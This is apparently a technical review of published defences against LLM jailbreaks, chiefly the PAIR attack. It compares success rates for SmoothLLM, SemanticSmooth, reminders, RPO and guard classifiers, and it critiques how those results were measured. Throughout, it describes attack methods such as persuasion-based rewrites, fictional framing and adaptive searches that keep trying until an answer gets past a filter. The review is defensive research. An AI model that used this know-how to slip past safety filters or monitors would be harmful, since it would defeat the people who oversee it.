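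Robey and colleagues also write that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but their table shows a fall from 76% to 12%, a factor of about six. The larger figure comes from a chart. They tried 5 to 10 copies and five levels of random change, then plotted the best combination. A defender would have to choose these settings before knowing which attacks were coming, so the table is the better guide.

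It isn't clear why both defences did so well on GPT-3.5. SmoothLLM may have worked because GPT-3.5 handles damaged text poorly. The JailbreakBench paper also tested SmoothLLM against an attack that combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search, and the results fit this explanation. The attack's success rate fell from 93% to 4% on GPT-3.5, but only from 78% to 56% on GPT-4.

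Damaged text cannot explain the perplexity filter's results, because the filter either rejects a prompt or passes it on unchanged. In the PAIR paper, the filter reduced successful attacks from 51 to 17 on GPT-3.5 but only from 88 to 81 on Vicuna, although the same attacker model wrote both sets of prompts. The prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 may have been further from ordinary prose, since PAIR needed an average of 33 queries per success there, compared with 10 on Vicuna.

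Alternatively, some prompts may have passed the filter but failed to produce the same answer a second time. The undefended rate in the PAIR paper comes from the original search, so a static test would count every such failure as a blocked attack. However, when Robey and colleagues deleted all non-dictionary words, PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 stayed at 76%. This is some evidence that the saved prompts still worked, though they may have carried over the old result for any prompt that the deletion left unchanged. Replaying the prompts without a defence would show how many of the jailbreaks were repeatable.

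### Why the results for Vicuna disagree

With SmoothLLM, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna is 39%, 47%, about 50% or 55%, depending on the paper. The share of attacks SmoothLLM blocks varies even more, because the papers also report different success rates without the defence.

Some of the difference comes from the attack prompts. PAIR's attacker model samples its prompts randomly, so two runs on the same requests produce different prompts. The PAIR and SmoothLLM papers both used Llama Guard as the judge, but PAIR's undefended success rate on GPT-3.5 is 51% in the PAIR paper and 76% in the SmoothLLM paper. The saved prompts must therefore have differed, unless the target model or the attack's settings had changed. *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* cites the SmoothLLM paper, and its 92% probably comes from an earlier version of that paper. The June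 2024 version reports an undefended rate of 82%.

The SmoothLLM paper also used less random change, altering 5% of the characters, while the PAIR and JailbreakBench papers altered 10%. More change should stop more attacks, and on Vicuna the PAIR paper does report a higher blocked share than the SmoothLLM paper (56% against 43%). But the PAIR paper's figures are slightly lower on the two GPT models, and the JailbreakBench paper reports the lowest blocked share of all on Vicuna. The percentage of changed characters therefore explains little of the disagreement.

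The judge probably matters more. Robey and colleagues used Llama Guard both for the vote inside SmoothLLM and for the final score, so a harmful answer that it missed in the vote was also scored as harmless. The JailbreakBench paper kept Llama Guard inside the defence but used Llama-3-70B for the final score, so a harmful answer that Llama Guard missed could still count as a successful attack.

To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose that all 10 copies of a prompt produce harmful answers and that Llama Guard has a 61% chance of missing each one, its miss rate for jailbreaks in the JailbreakBench comparison. If the misses are independent, the vote detects the jailbreak only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer that Llama Guard classifies as a successful defence.

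The real effect must be much smaller. The 10 answers resemble one another, so Llama Guard will tend to miss all of them or none. PAIR also selected its prompts by searching for answers that its judge classified as harmful. Nor does the judge seem to be the whole explanation, since the JailbreakBench paper should then report weaker results for SmoothLLM on every model, but its result on GPT-3.5 is the strongest of the three. Still, the JailbreakBench figures are probably the most trustworthy of the three sets, because the final judge was independent of the defence and agreed with human labels far more often.

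Chance also explains part of the disagreement. The 95% intervals on Vicuna are about 45% to 66% for the PAIR paper and 32% to 53% for the SmoothLLM paper, so these two results may not really differ. The JailbreakBench interval is 11% to 30%, well below the PAIR paper's. The SmoothLLM paper gives two results for the same test of GCG on GPT-4, 0% in one table and 3% in another. Differences of a few points between any of these figures are too small to be meaningful.

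### Results for other persuasive prompts

The claim is about socially engineered attacks in general, and PAIR is only one of them. Zeng and colleagues built an attack from 40 persuasion techniques described in psychology, marketing and related fields. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 230 prompts that had already worked, to rewrite any harmful request using a chosen technique. Each trial goes through the 40 techniques until a prompt succeeds, and the attack allows 10 trials, or up to 400 prompts per request. A GPT-4 judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counts as a jailbreak.

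This attack succeeded on 92% of requests against Llama-2 and GPT-4, and on 94% against GPT-3.5. It barely worked on the Claude models, so Zeng and colleagues did not test defences on them. In a comparison limited to three trials, it succeeded on 88% of requests against GPT-4, while PAIR succeeded on 54% using 40 parallel conversations of three rounds each.

The claim holds for both GPT models in these tests. The best defence, Rephrase, blocked 38% on GPT-3.5 and 35% on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues point out that 60% of requests still succeeded on GPT-4, more than the 54% that PAIR achieved with no defence. With only 50 requests, the 95% interval for the share blocked on GPT-4 is about 21% to 49%, so its upper end is just below half. The claim fails on Llama-2, where Retokenize blocked 74% and Rephrase 63%.

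Zeng and colleagues conclude that defences work less well on more capable models, possibly because such models understand an altered prompt better. Their results support this for Rephrase, Retokenize and RAIN, the defences that had a substantial effect on at least one model, but not for the four defences based on random changes or deletions, three of which had no effect on Llama-2. The comparison covers only three models from two developers, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. The high blocked share on Llama-2 also has a drawback, because Rephrase and Retokenize alter harmless requests too, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge could make a model less helpful.

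On GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM's random changes blocked at most 19% of these attacks, compared with 80% or more of PAIR attacks. One possible reason is that a static test of PAIR replays a single saved prompt for each request, whereas Zeng and colleagues report success over 10 trials, which may have given each request many chances to get through. Their version of the defence may also differ from SmoothLLM, since they describe it as a method of detecting attacks from changes in the output. They left out perplexity filters on the grounds that their prompts are coherent and have low perplexity.

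Results for hand-written prompts on Vicuna are similar. JailbreakBench includes a popular role-play template shared online. It succeeded on 90% of requests without a defence, 73% with SmoothLLM and 90% with the perplexity filter. SmoothLLM therefore blocked 19% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, and the filter blocked none. The template failed on Llama-2 and the GPT models even without a defence, so it can only test defences on Vicuna.

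*JailbreakRadar* (2024) compares eight defences that operate outside the target model, including a perplexity filter and several classifiers, across eight language models. No defence stopped every kind of attack, and PAIR was one of four attacks that remained effective. The perplexity filter worked mainly on GCG prompts and on requests translated into Zulu, to which a model trained mostly on English assigns low probability. The early defences therefore had serious gaps, but the finding that PAIR "remained effective" does not establish that they blocked under half of its attacks.

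### What the claim leaves out

The claim covers only attacks that worked without a defence, so it does not mean that most harmful requests got through. In the PAIR paper, 75 of the 100 harmful requests tested on GPT-4 produced no jailbreak when SmoothLLM was in place.

Static tests, which replay saved prompts, tend to overstate how much a defence blocks, so results below one half are stronger evidence than results above it. SmoothLLM's 20% block rate on Vicuna is strong evidence that it is inadequate there. Its 80% on GPT-3.5 disproves the claim that the best early defences block under half of attacks, but only for saved prompts.

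Zeng and colleagues criticise early defences for assuming that an attack will contain gibberish, and both SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter rely on that assumption. Erase-and-Check, which checks a prompt for harmful content, left PAIR with a success rate of at most 2% in the JailbreakBench tests, so the low shares blocked by the other two defences do not show that fluent prompts are inherently hard to block.

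For the same reason, the claim doesn't show how well the defences of 2025 and 2026 work. Its figures come from 2024 papers and older target models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the PAIR paper's static comparison of SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter almost word for word, and adds no newer defences to it. Systems that screen prompts and answers with trained classifiers, and models trained specifically to resist jailbreaks, need to be measured separately.

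## Defences that rewrite the request or remind the model of its rules

Rewriting defences have a language model paraphrase, summarise or otherwise reword the user's text, hoping to remove the persuasive framing and expose the harmful request. Reminders leave the text unchanged and add an instruction to behave responsibly. In static tests on Vicuna, the best rewriting defences blocked about 80% of PAIR attacks, compared with 20% to 56% for SmoothLLM. A simple reminder blocked only 8% on GPT-3.5. Later reminders did much better in some tests, but one had almost no effect on GPT-4 with a different set of harmful requests.

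### SemanticSmooth

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept SmoothLLM's vote but replaced its random typing errors with rewrites that try to preserve the prompt's meaning. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, uses seven kinds of rewrite:

- Spelling: correct typing and grammar errors.
- Tense: put every verb into the past tense.
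- Synonyms: replace nouns and verbs with similar words.
- Translation: express the prompt in French.
- Summary: shorten the prompt.
- Paraphrase: say the same thing in other words.
- Format: convert the prompt to Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists.

The target model itself rewrites the prompt, and random sampling makes each version slightly different. The vote then works as in SmoothLLM, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Each version needs two calls to the target model, one to rewrite the prompt and one to answer it, whereas SmoothLLM needs one.

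Different prompts call for different rewrites. Correcting the spelling destroys much of a GCG suffix but barely changes a PAIR prompt, while a summary may drop the fictional setting that a PAIR prompt relies on. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network, which they call a policy, to read each prompt and assign a probability to each rewrite. The training maximises

reward = average score on attack prompts + average score on harmless prompts

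An attack prompt scores +1 if the model refuses the rewritten version and −1 if it complies. A harmless prompt scores +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The table shows PAIR's success rate on 50 AdvBench requests and two measures of ordinary usefulness. InstructionFollow measures how often answers meet explicit requirements, such as writing only in lower case. AlpacaEval measures the percentage of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older model.

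| Defence | PAIR on Vicuna-13B, static | PAIR on Vicuna-13B, adaptive | PAIR on GPT-3.5, static | PAIR on GPT-3.5, adaptive | InstructionFollow, Vicuna-13B | AlpacaEval, Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 92% | 52% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 46% | 48% | 60% | 36% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Paraphrase only | 40% | 64% | 50% | 38% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Summary only | 28% | 38% | 34% | 26% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
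| Random mix of all seven | 44% | 58% | 38% | 40% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned policy | 20% | 34% | 28% | 20% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

With the learned policy, SemanticSmooth blocked 80% of attacks on Vicuna in the static test and 55% in the adaptive one. On GPT-3.5, it blocked 70% and 62%. The attack success rates are hard to compare between the two tests because the undefended rates differ widely. Without a defence, PAIR succeeded on 86% of requests to Llama-2 in the static test but only 16% in the adaptive one, so the static prompts probably came from a longer search or were selected because they worked.

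The learned policy lowered Vicuna's scores by about 2.5 points on each measure of usefulness, and GPT-3.5's by slightly less. Llama-2's scores fell much further, from 44.7% to 31.1% on InstructionFollow and from 90.4% to 81.9% on AlpacaEval.

The defence barely reduces Vicuna's performance on harmless prompts because the policy mostly chooses spelling and tense changes for them and keeps summaries and reformatting for attacks, so it has in effect partly learned to recognise an attack. Its training data included PAIR and GCG prompts and harmless prompts from InstructionFollow, which gave it an advantage in these tests even though the individual prompts were new. However, it also lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks and was not in the training data, from 100% to 26% on Vicuna. Summaries alone lowered it to 28%, so much of this protection may come from summarising.

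The published version of *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) claims "strong robustness", whereas the abstract of the 2024 preprint claimed "state-of-the-art robustness".

### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches. Their defence, DR-Smoothing, first damages each copy of the prompt and then repairs it:

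1. Disrupt: change q% of each of N copies at random, either by character, as in SmoothLLM, or by inserting, deleting or substituting whole words.
2. Rectify: rewrite each damaged copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations, which a learned policy or a random draw selects.
3. Vote: have the target model answer every copy, and count the refusals.
4. Respond: if more than half of the answers comply, return the model's answer to the original prompt. Otherwise return one of the refusals.

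The second step is needed because language models are rarely trained on garbled text and may respond to it unpredictably. The fourth step benefits ordinary users, who normally get an answer to exactly what they wrote. But an attack that passes the vote also reaches the model in its original form.

Lin and colleagues compared the kinds of disruption with q = 10% and N = 10. The brackets give the blocked share.

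| Change | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% |
| Insert characters | 6% (94%) | 78% (20%) |
| Swap characters | 3% (97%) | 72% (27%) |
| Patch characters | 10% (89%) | 78% (20%) |
| Insert words | 23% (76%) | 60% (39%) |
| Delete words | 26% (73%) | 60% (39%) |
| Substitute words | 17% (82%) | 50% (49%) |

Word-level changes worked better than character-level changes against PAIR, but the reverse was true for GCG. A PAIR prompt usually stays readable despite scattered typing errors, whereas deleting or replacing a word removes that word's meaning. Many small errors disrupt a GCG prompt more than a few changed words do.

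Each kind of change blocked fewer than half of the PAIR attacks on its own. These rates probably come from disrupting the request without repairing it, since the complete defence did much better. They are also hard to reconcile with the 52% that Lin and colleagues report for SmoothLLM on Vicuna, because SmoothLLM uses the same three character-level changes.

The next table gives PAIR's success rate against the complete defences, with the static result before the slash and the adaptive result after it.

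| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% / 60% | 6% / 8% | 24% / 28% | 34% / 40% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 22% / 28% | 4% / 4% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 22% |
| DR-Smoothing, random choice | 36% / 40% | 2% / 4% | 20% / 24% | 22% / 30% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned policy | 20% / 22% | 2% / 2% | 10% / 12% | 12% / 16% |

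With the learned policy, DR-Smoothing blocked 80% of static attacks on Vicuna and 79% on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's InstructionFollow score fell slightly, from 38.1% to 36.7%, compared with a score of 19.8% under SmoothLLM.

It is less certain how much the disruption stage adds against PAIR. Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of the repair stage only for GCG. For PAIR, the nearest comparison is with SemanticSmooth, which rewrites without disrupting first. All the PAIR rates are even numbers, which suggests a test set of 50 requests. The two-point static advantage on Vicuna would then be a difference of one request. The 12-point advantage on GPT-3.5 is more substantial.

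Lin and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per prompt with 10 copies and 0.7 seconds for the baseline, yet they conclude that the extra computation is not significant. Using two copies takes 1.6 seconds, but they tested that setting only against GCG.

### What the guarantee assumes

The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about the vote. Let α be the probability that the model refuses a single altered copy. The defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

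α ≥ ½ + √[ ln(1/ε) ÷ (2N) ]

For a 95% chance of success, α must be at least 0.89 with 10 copies or 0.62 with 100. As with SmoothLLM's vote, this helps only if the model already refuses most altered copies, and it probably doesn't for many of the PAIR prompts that still get through.

The bound is only a sufficient condition and is quite loose, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. An exact calculation for 10 copies gives a success probability of about 95% when α is 0.70.

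To connect α with the amount of disruption, they also assume that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + L × q

In other words, refusals rise by at least a fixed amount for every percentage point of disruption. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but that term normally describes the maximum rate at which a function can change, and this argument needs the minimum. They report no measured value of L for PAIR. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's measurements for SmoothLLM also count against a steady rise in refusals, since PAIR's success rate declined slowly and levelled off above zero.

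In theory, the repair stage reduces the disruption needed because rewriting changes the prompt further. But a paraphrase can change nearly every word and still preserve the persuasion. Lin and colleagues plotted how far their defence moved a sample of prompts in the model's internal representation of meaning, and the successful cases had moved less than the failures.

### When a paraphrase makes the request look harmless

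Paraphrasing a prompt fails as a defence if the paraphrase keeps the persuasive setting. It can also fail by softening the request so much that its wording no longer triggers a refusal.

Ji and colleagues give an example in which the summary of a PAIR prompt keeps its fictional setting. The original prompt places a request about mail fraud in a world where crime is legal. The summary is two sentences shorter but keeps the fictional character, the request and the instruction on how to begin the answer. A faithful summary can therefore preserve most of what makes an attack work.

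The adaptive results suggest that this is a common problem for paraphrases. On Vicuna, paraphrasing alone blocked 60% of attacks in the static test but only 16% in the adaptive one, while summarising blocked 72% and 50%. When PAIR runs against the defended model, it can keep searching until it finds a prompt that still works after the rewrite, and a paraphrase preserves more of the prompt than a summary does. Summaries also discard more of ordinary users' requests, and they lowered Vicuna's InstructionFollow score from 46.8% to 29.1%.

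Voting over several paraphrases does not solve this. In the static test on Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was 40% against the vote and 36% against a simpler defence that paraphrases the prompt once.

Paraphrasing may also protect more capable models less. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) tested simple rephrasing on the JailbreakBench requests. Rephrasing lowered PAIR's success rate from 82% to 25% on Vicuna and from 76% to 22% on GPT-3.5, but only from 50% to 35% on GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is a 30% relative reduction, close to the 35% that Zeng and colleagues found for rephrasing their own persuasive prompts.

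Rewording can make a forbidden request look harmless, so a model that rewords requests can create a jailbreak as well as remove one. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) describes an attack in which models reword forbidden questions in milder language, without adding an elaborate scenario. Against GPT-3.5, this succeeded on 81.0% of 390 questions, while asking the original questions up to 25 times succeeded on 34.4%.

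Takemoto's success rate does not apply to a defender's paraphraser, which is instructed to preserve the meaning of the request. Some softened requests will also have drifted so far from the original that the answer is harmless. Success rates alone do not separate cases in which a defensive paraphrase hid the harm from those in which the persuasive setting survived. Measuring how often the paraphrase hides the harm would require comparing each rewritten prompt and its answer with the original request.

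### A reminder around the prompt

A self-reminder surrounds the user's query with instructions to answer responsibly and avoid harmful content. It needs no extra calls to the model, and it had worked well against hand-written jailbreaks. Takemoto tested it on GPT-3.5 with the same 390 questions.

| Attack | Without the reminder | With the reminder | Blocked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 51.3% | 35.9% | 30% |
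| PAIR | 72.8% | 67.2% | 8% |
| Takemoto's rewording attack | 81.0% | 75.4% | 7% |

Takemoto's explanation is that the reminder helps the model recognise the distinctive instructions that set up the attack in hand-written jailbreaks. PAIR's finished prompts are simpler and contain less of this language. His length measurements are consistent with this, since PAIR's successful prompts on GPT-3.5 were a median of only 20 words longer than the original questions.

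The drop for PAIR amounts to about 22 questions, which could be chance if the attack was run afresh for each condition. Reminders might also work better on clearly harmful requests than on this test set, which includes questions about investments, medical symptoms and political campaigning, many of which GPT-3.5 answered without any attack. With the reminder, hand-written jailbreaks succeeded only about as often as the plain questions, while PAIR kept most of its advantage over them.

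### A reminder during the model's thinking

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives a defender another place to put a reminder. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied these steps in DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small open reasoning model. The model questioned whether the request was acceptable in about 15% of the paragraphs in responses that ended safely, compared with about 4% in unsafe responses.

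Their defence, SafeRemind, inserts such a question when the model fails to produce one. At the end of each paragraph of thinking, it calculates the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Low entropy means the model assigns most of the probability to a few possible continuations. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has settled on a line of reasoning. If the entropy H falls below 0.5, SafeRemind inserts a fixed text containing a question about whether the request is harmful, a list of forbidden categories and a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough. By default, it does this at most once per response. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over its thinking, so a developer who receives only finished answers could not add it.

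In a static test with the JailbreakBench requests, SafeRemind raised the percentage of safe answers to PAIR prompts from 68% to 91%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. This cut PAIR's success rate from 32% to 9%, a relative reduction of 72%. Outright refusals, identified by searching for set phrases, rose from 13% to 47%. Many of the answers that weren't refusals may have been harmless, but Llama Guard 3 may also have missed some harmful ones.

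The attack was also unusually weak in this test. When the model had no defence, Llama Guard 3 marked 47% of its answers to the plain requests as unsafe, but only 32% of its answers to PAIR's versions. PAIR still lowered the refusal rate from 52% to 13%, so the model may have complied more often but given less harmful answers. SafeRemind's 91% would be stronger evidence if PAIR had made the model more dangerous.

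Another experiment used plain harmful requests to test the position of the reminder. A reminder in the prompt raised the share of safe answers from 53% to 86%, a permanent reminder in the thinking raised it to 100%, and the entropy trigger raised it to 90%. The trigger affected ordinary use least, as measured by accuracy on a mathematics test. The undefended model scored 88.4%, compared with 86.2% with the trigger, 79.6% with the permanent reminder in the thinking and 63.2% with the reminder in the prompt.

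Even with the trigger, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.4% to 19.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to requests about sensitive subjects, such as a factual question about an illegal drug. SafeRemind blocked a much larger share of PAIR attacks than Takemoto's self-reminder, but the models, requests and reminder texts all differed, so the comparison does not show that SafeRemind did better because it placed the reminder in the model's thinking.

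### Robust Prompt Optimization

A reminder does not have to be readable. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), the defence that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses a search like GCG's to find a 20-token suffix that makes the model refuse. The service adds this suffix after every user's prompt. The search alternates between two steps:

1. Attack: with the current suffix in place, generate several jailbreaks and choose the one that makes a harmful answer most probable.
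2. Defend: replace tokens in the suffix to minimise −log p(refusal | jailbreak prompt and suffix).

Zhou and colleagues optimised a defensive suffix on Llama-2 for 500 steps, using 25 AdvBench requests. They chose new jailbreaks every 50 steps from PAIR, GCG and a set of hand-written prompts. They then used the finished suffix unchanged on other models.

| Target model | PAIR on JailbreakBench | Blocked share | PAIR on HarmBench | Blocked share |
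|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 80% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 100% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 92% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 88% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 8% |

The JailbreakBench results are among the best for any defence that adds text. Much of the benefit may not require optimisation, since placing examples of refusals in the prompt lowered PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 10%.

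On HarmBench, the protection of GPT-4 almost disappeared. Attack success fell by only 2.6 points, or about 10 of 400 requests. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to new attacks and new kinds of request, such as those involving copyright. But PAIR was one of the attacks used in the optimisation, so the new attacks can't explain the weaker result for PAIR. The different requests may explain it, or the choice of judge may, because the JailbreakBench results rely on Llama Guard, which misses many real jailbreaks.

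PAIR's success rate rose only from 16% to 20% when Zhou and colleagues ran it against Vicuna with the suffix in place. They also give a bound on how well RPO should work against unknown attacks, but the printed formula appears to have a sign error. It implies that protection improves as the unknown attack gets stronger, while they correctly explain that protection should get worse.

The suffix takes almost no extra compute to run, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most two points. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4 from 9.32 to 9.20. The model also sometimes mentions the suffix in its answer, mainly when the user's prompt is short. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer prompts, but this would leave the model unprotected against short attacks, including some of PAIR's.

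## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers, alone and in layers

A guard classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as safe or unsafe, so that a service can refuse whatever it flags. In static tests, the best guard classifiers stop nearly all PAIR attacks. Erase-and-Check, which runs a classifier on several shortened versions of each prompt, limited PAIR's success rate to at most 2% on four models. Other tests show much weaker results, and in one, PAIR still succeeded on 16% of requests with eight defences running at once. Filters tend to miss the same attacks, so several together block less than their separate results suggest.

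### What a guard classifier reads

Llama Guard, which served as a judge in several of the tests above, is a typical guard classifier. It is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to apply a written policy. It replies "safe" or "unsafe" and names any policy category that the text violates. The policy that Chao and colleagues gave it has seven categories, including violence, criminal planning and self-harm, and most of them list what an assistant should not do and what it may discuss. A policy limits what a classifier can catch. JailbreakBench includes requests for tailored expert advice and for high-risk government decisions, and none of the seven categories clearly covers these.

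A classifier that screens prompts can block a request before the target model writes anything. This saves computation and gives the attacker no answer to learn from. A classifier that screens answers is harder to fool with an innocent-looking prompt, but the service must either delay the answer until it has been checked or be ready to cut it off partway.

Reading the whole exchange adds context. It can show that a harmless-looking list of quantities answers a dangerous question, or that an alarming account of a massacre answers a question about history.

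### Filters around seven models

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured how much protection such filters add to the target model's own safety training. They merged five collections of harmful requests, removed near-duplicates and kept 417, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They ran PAIR and other attacks against seven unfiltered models, then passed the resulting prompts and answers through six filters. The PAIR results are therefore all static, meaning that PAIR could not revise its prompts in response to the filters.

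Their main measure is the pass rate:

pass rate = requests for which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer ÷ all harmful requests

The table gives PAIR results for three of the filters: the original Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a classifier without special training. GPT-4 judged whether the attacks succeeded.

| Target model | PAIR's success without a filter | Prompts flagged by Llama Guard | Answers flagged by Llama Guard | Passed Llama Guard | Passed OpenAI moderation | Passed o3 |
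|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% | 18% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 82% | 79% | 8% | 37% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 77% | 61% | 16% | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 56% | 62% | 31% | 29% | 50% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 38% | 25% | 48% | 50% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 75% | 6% | 24% | 41% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 67% | 11% | 27% | 29% | 9% |

The pass rate includes failed attacks that the filter lets through, so it differs from PAIR's success rate with the filter in place. If the target model refuses, its answer contains nothing harmful to flag, and the request may pass. More requests can therefore pass the filter than PAIR jailbroke without it, as happened with Llama-3.1.

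A successful attack must both jailbreak the model and get past the filter, so the success rate can't exceed the pass rate. On Vicuna, at most 8% of requests can have succeeded with Llama Guard in place, so it blocked at least 89% of the attacks that worked without it. The same calculation gives minimums of 90% on Mistral, 48% on GPT-4-Turbo and 11% on GPT-4o. With o3 as the filter, the minimum is 89% on GPT-4-Turbo and 93% on GPT-4o. The true shares may be considerably higher, particularly where many attacks failed to jailbreak the model.

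Llama Guard missed many jailbreaks even when it read the answers. GPT-4 judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers to be jailbreaks, but Llama Guard flagged only 25%, so it must have missed more than half of them. On Mistral, it missed at least about one in five. Xin and colleagues observe that successful attacks on the well-defended Llama models produce answers that are harder to detect, and the same may be true of the GPT models. GPT-4 may also have counted some mild answers as jailbreaks.

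A few of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged 57% of the PAIR prompts for GPT-4-Turbo. A flagged prompt cannot pass, so the pass rate should be at most 43%, but the published rate is 50%. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

### False alarms and cost

Xin and colleagues also ran the filters on ordinary harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, without any attack.

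| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless counterparts flagged | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 s |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 s |

Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier for spotting attack prompts, flagged nearly everything, including at least 99% of PAIR prompts on every target model. Xin and colleagues count it among the effective filters, but a filter that rejected all text would score slightly better. Their main finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, is weak for the same reason. Prompt Guard labels text as harmless, an injected instruction or a jailbreak, and it may have flagged so much because both of the last two labels were counted as attacks.

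The harmless counterparts, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, are deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Physical harm, privacy and sexual content accounted for the largest shares of the mistakes. Xin and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to alarming words in innocent contexts.

The strongest usable filter was also expensive. A check by o3 cost about one cent and took 7.22 seconds, while Llama Guard took a small fraction of a second. (The paper's text gives these times in milliseconds, but its table gives them in seconds, which is far more plausible for a reasoning model.)

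A small experiment by Xin and colleagues shows how much a filter's measured protection depends on whether the attack is static or adapts to the filter. They used TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a relative of PAIR that explores several revisions in parallel and drops the least promising. Against Mistral without a filter, TAP succeeded on 97.6% of requests. With OpenAI's moderation filter in place, it succeeded on 28.4% when it ignored the filter and on 88.3% when it kept searching until an answer passed. Relative to TAP's success without a filter, the reduction therefore shrank from 71% to 10%, though the attacker needed about two-thirds more rounds.

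### Erase-and-Check

Erase-and-Check does not rely on a single reading of the prompt. In the version for attacks that add a suffix, it works as follows:

1. Erase tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, up to a limit of d tokens, and keep every shortened version.
2. Run a safety classifier on the original prompt and on each shortened version.
3. Reject the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. Otherwise, send the original to the target model.

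If an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the plain request. The defence is therefore guaranteed to catch the attack, whatever the suffix, as long as the classifier catches the plain request.

Chao and colleagues set d to 20, the usual length of a GCG suffix, and used Llama Guard as the classifier. The table shows attack success rates without and with the defence in their static test on the JailbreakBench requests.

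| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 2% | 34% → 1% |
| GCG | 80% → 17% | 3% → 1% | 47% → 3% | 4% → 2% |
| Popular role-play template | 90% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Template with random-search suffix | 89% → 24% | 90% → 25% | 93% → 8% | 78% → 10% |

Erase-and-Check removed 171 of PAIR's 174 successes, or 98%. The result on Llama-2 adds nothing, since PAIR had no successes there to remove.

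The guarantee cannot explain why Llama Guard caught every successful PAIR prompt, because a PAIR prompt has no suffix to erase. Cutting up to 20 tokens from the end usually leaves most of the scenario and the request in place, so the classifier must have recognised the persuasive text as harmful, in full or in a shortened form. GCG, which the defence was designed to stop, was more successful against it than PAIR. If the guarantee held in this test, Llama Guard must have missed at least 17 of the plain requests behind the GCG attacks on Vicuna. A PAIR prompt may give a classifier more evidence of harm than a plain request does, because it describes the goal and the setting at length.

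### Did Llama Guard mark its own work?

As in the JailbreakBench test of SmoothLLM, Llama Guard was part of the defence and Llama-3-70B judged the final answers, so Llama Guard was not used to evaluate its own performance.

Chao and colleagues call Llama Guard the defence's "jailbreak judge", and they print instructions for it to judge an answer, with the prompt as context. Their version of Erase-and-Check may therefore have checked answers as well as prompts. PAIR may also have used Llama Guard to decide when to stop searching, as it did in the July 2024 PAIR paper. If so, the saved prompts would be those whose answers Llama Guard had already marked as harmful, and if the defence did check answers, the same classifier would easily recognise them again.

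Neither point is certain, but if both are true, they would explain why a model that missed 60.9% of real jailbreaks in the judge comparison appears to miss almost none here. Repeating the test with PAIR prompts selected by a different judge would show whether this explanation is correct.

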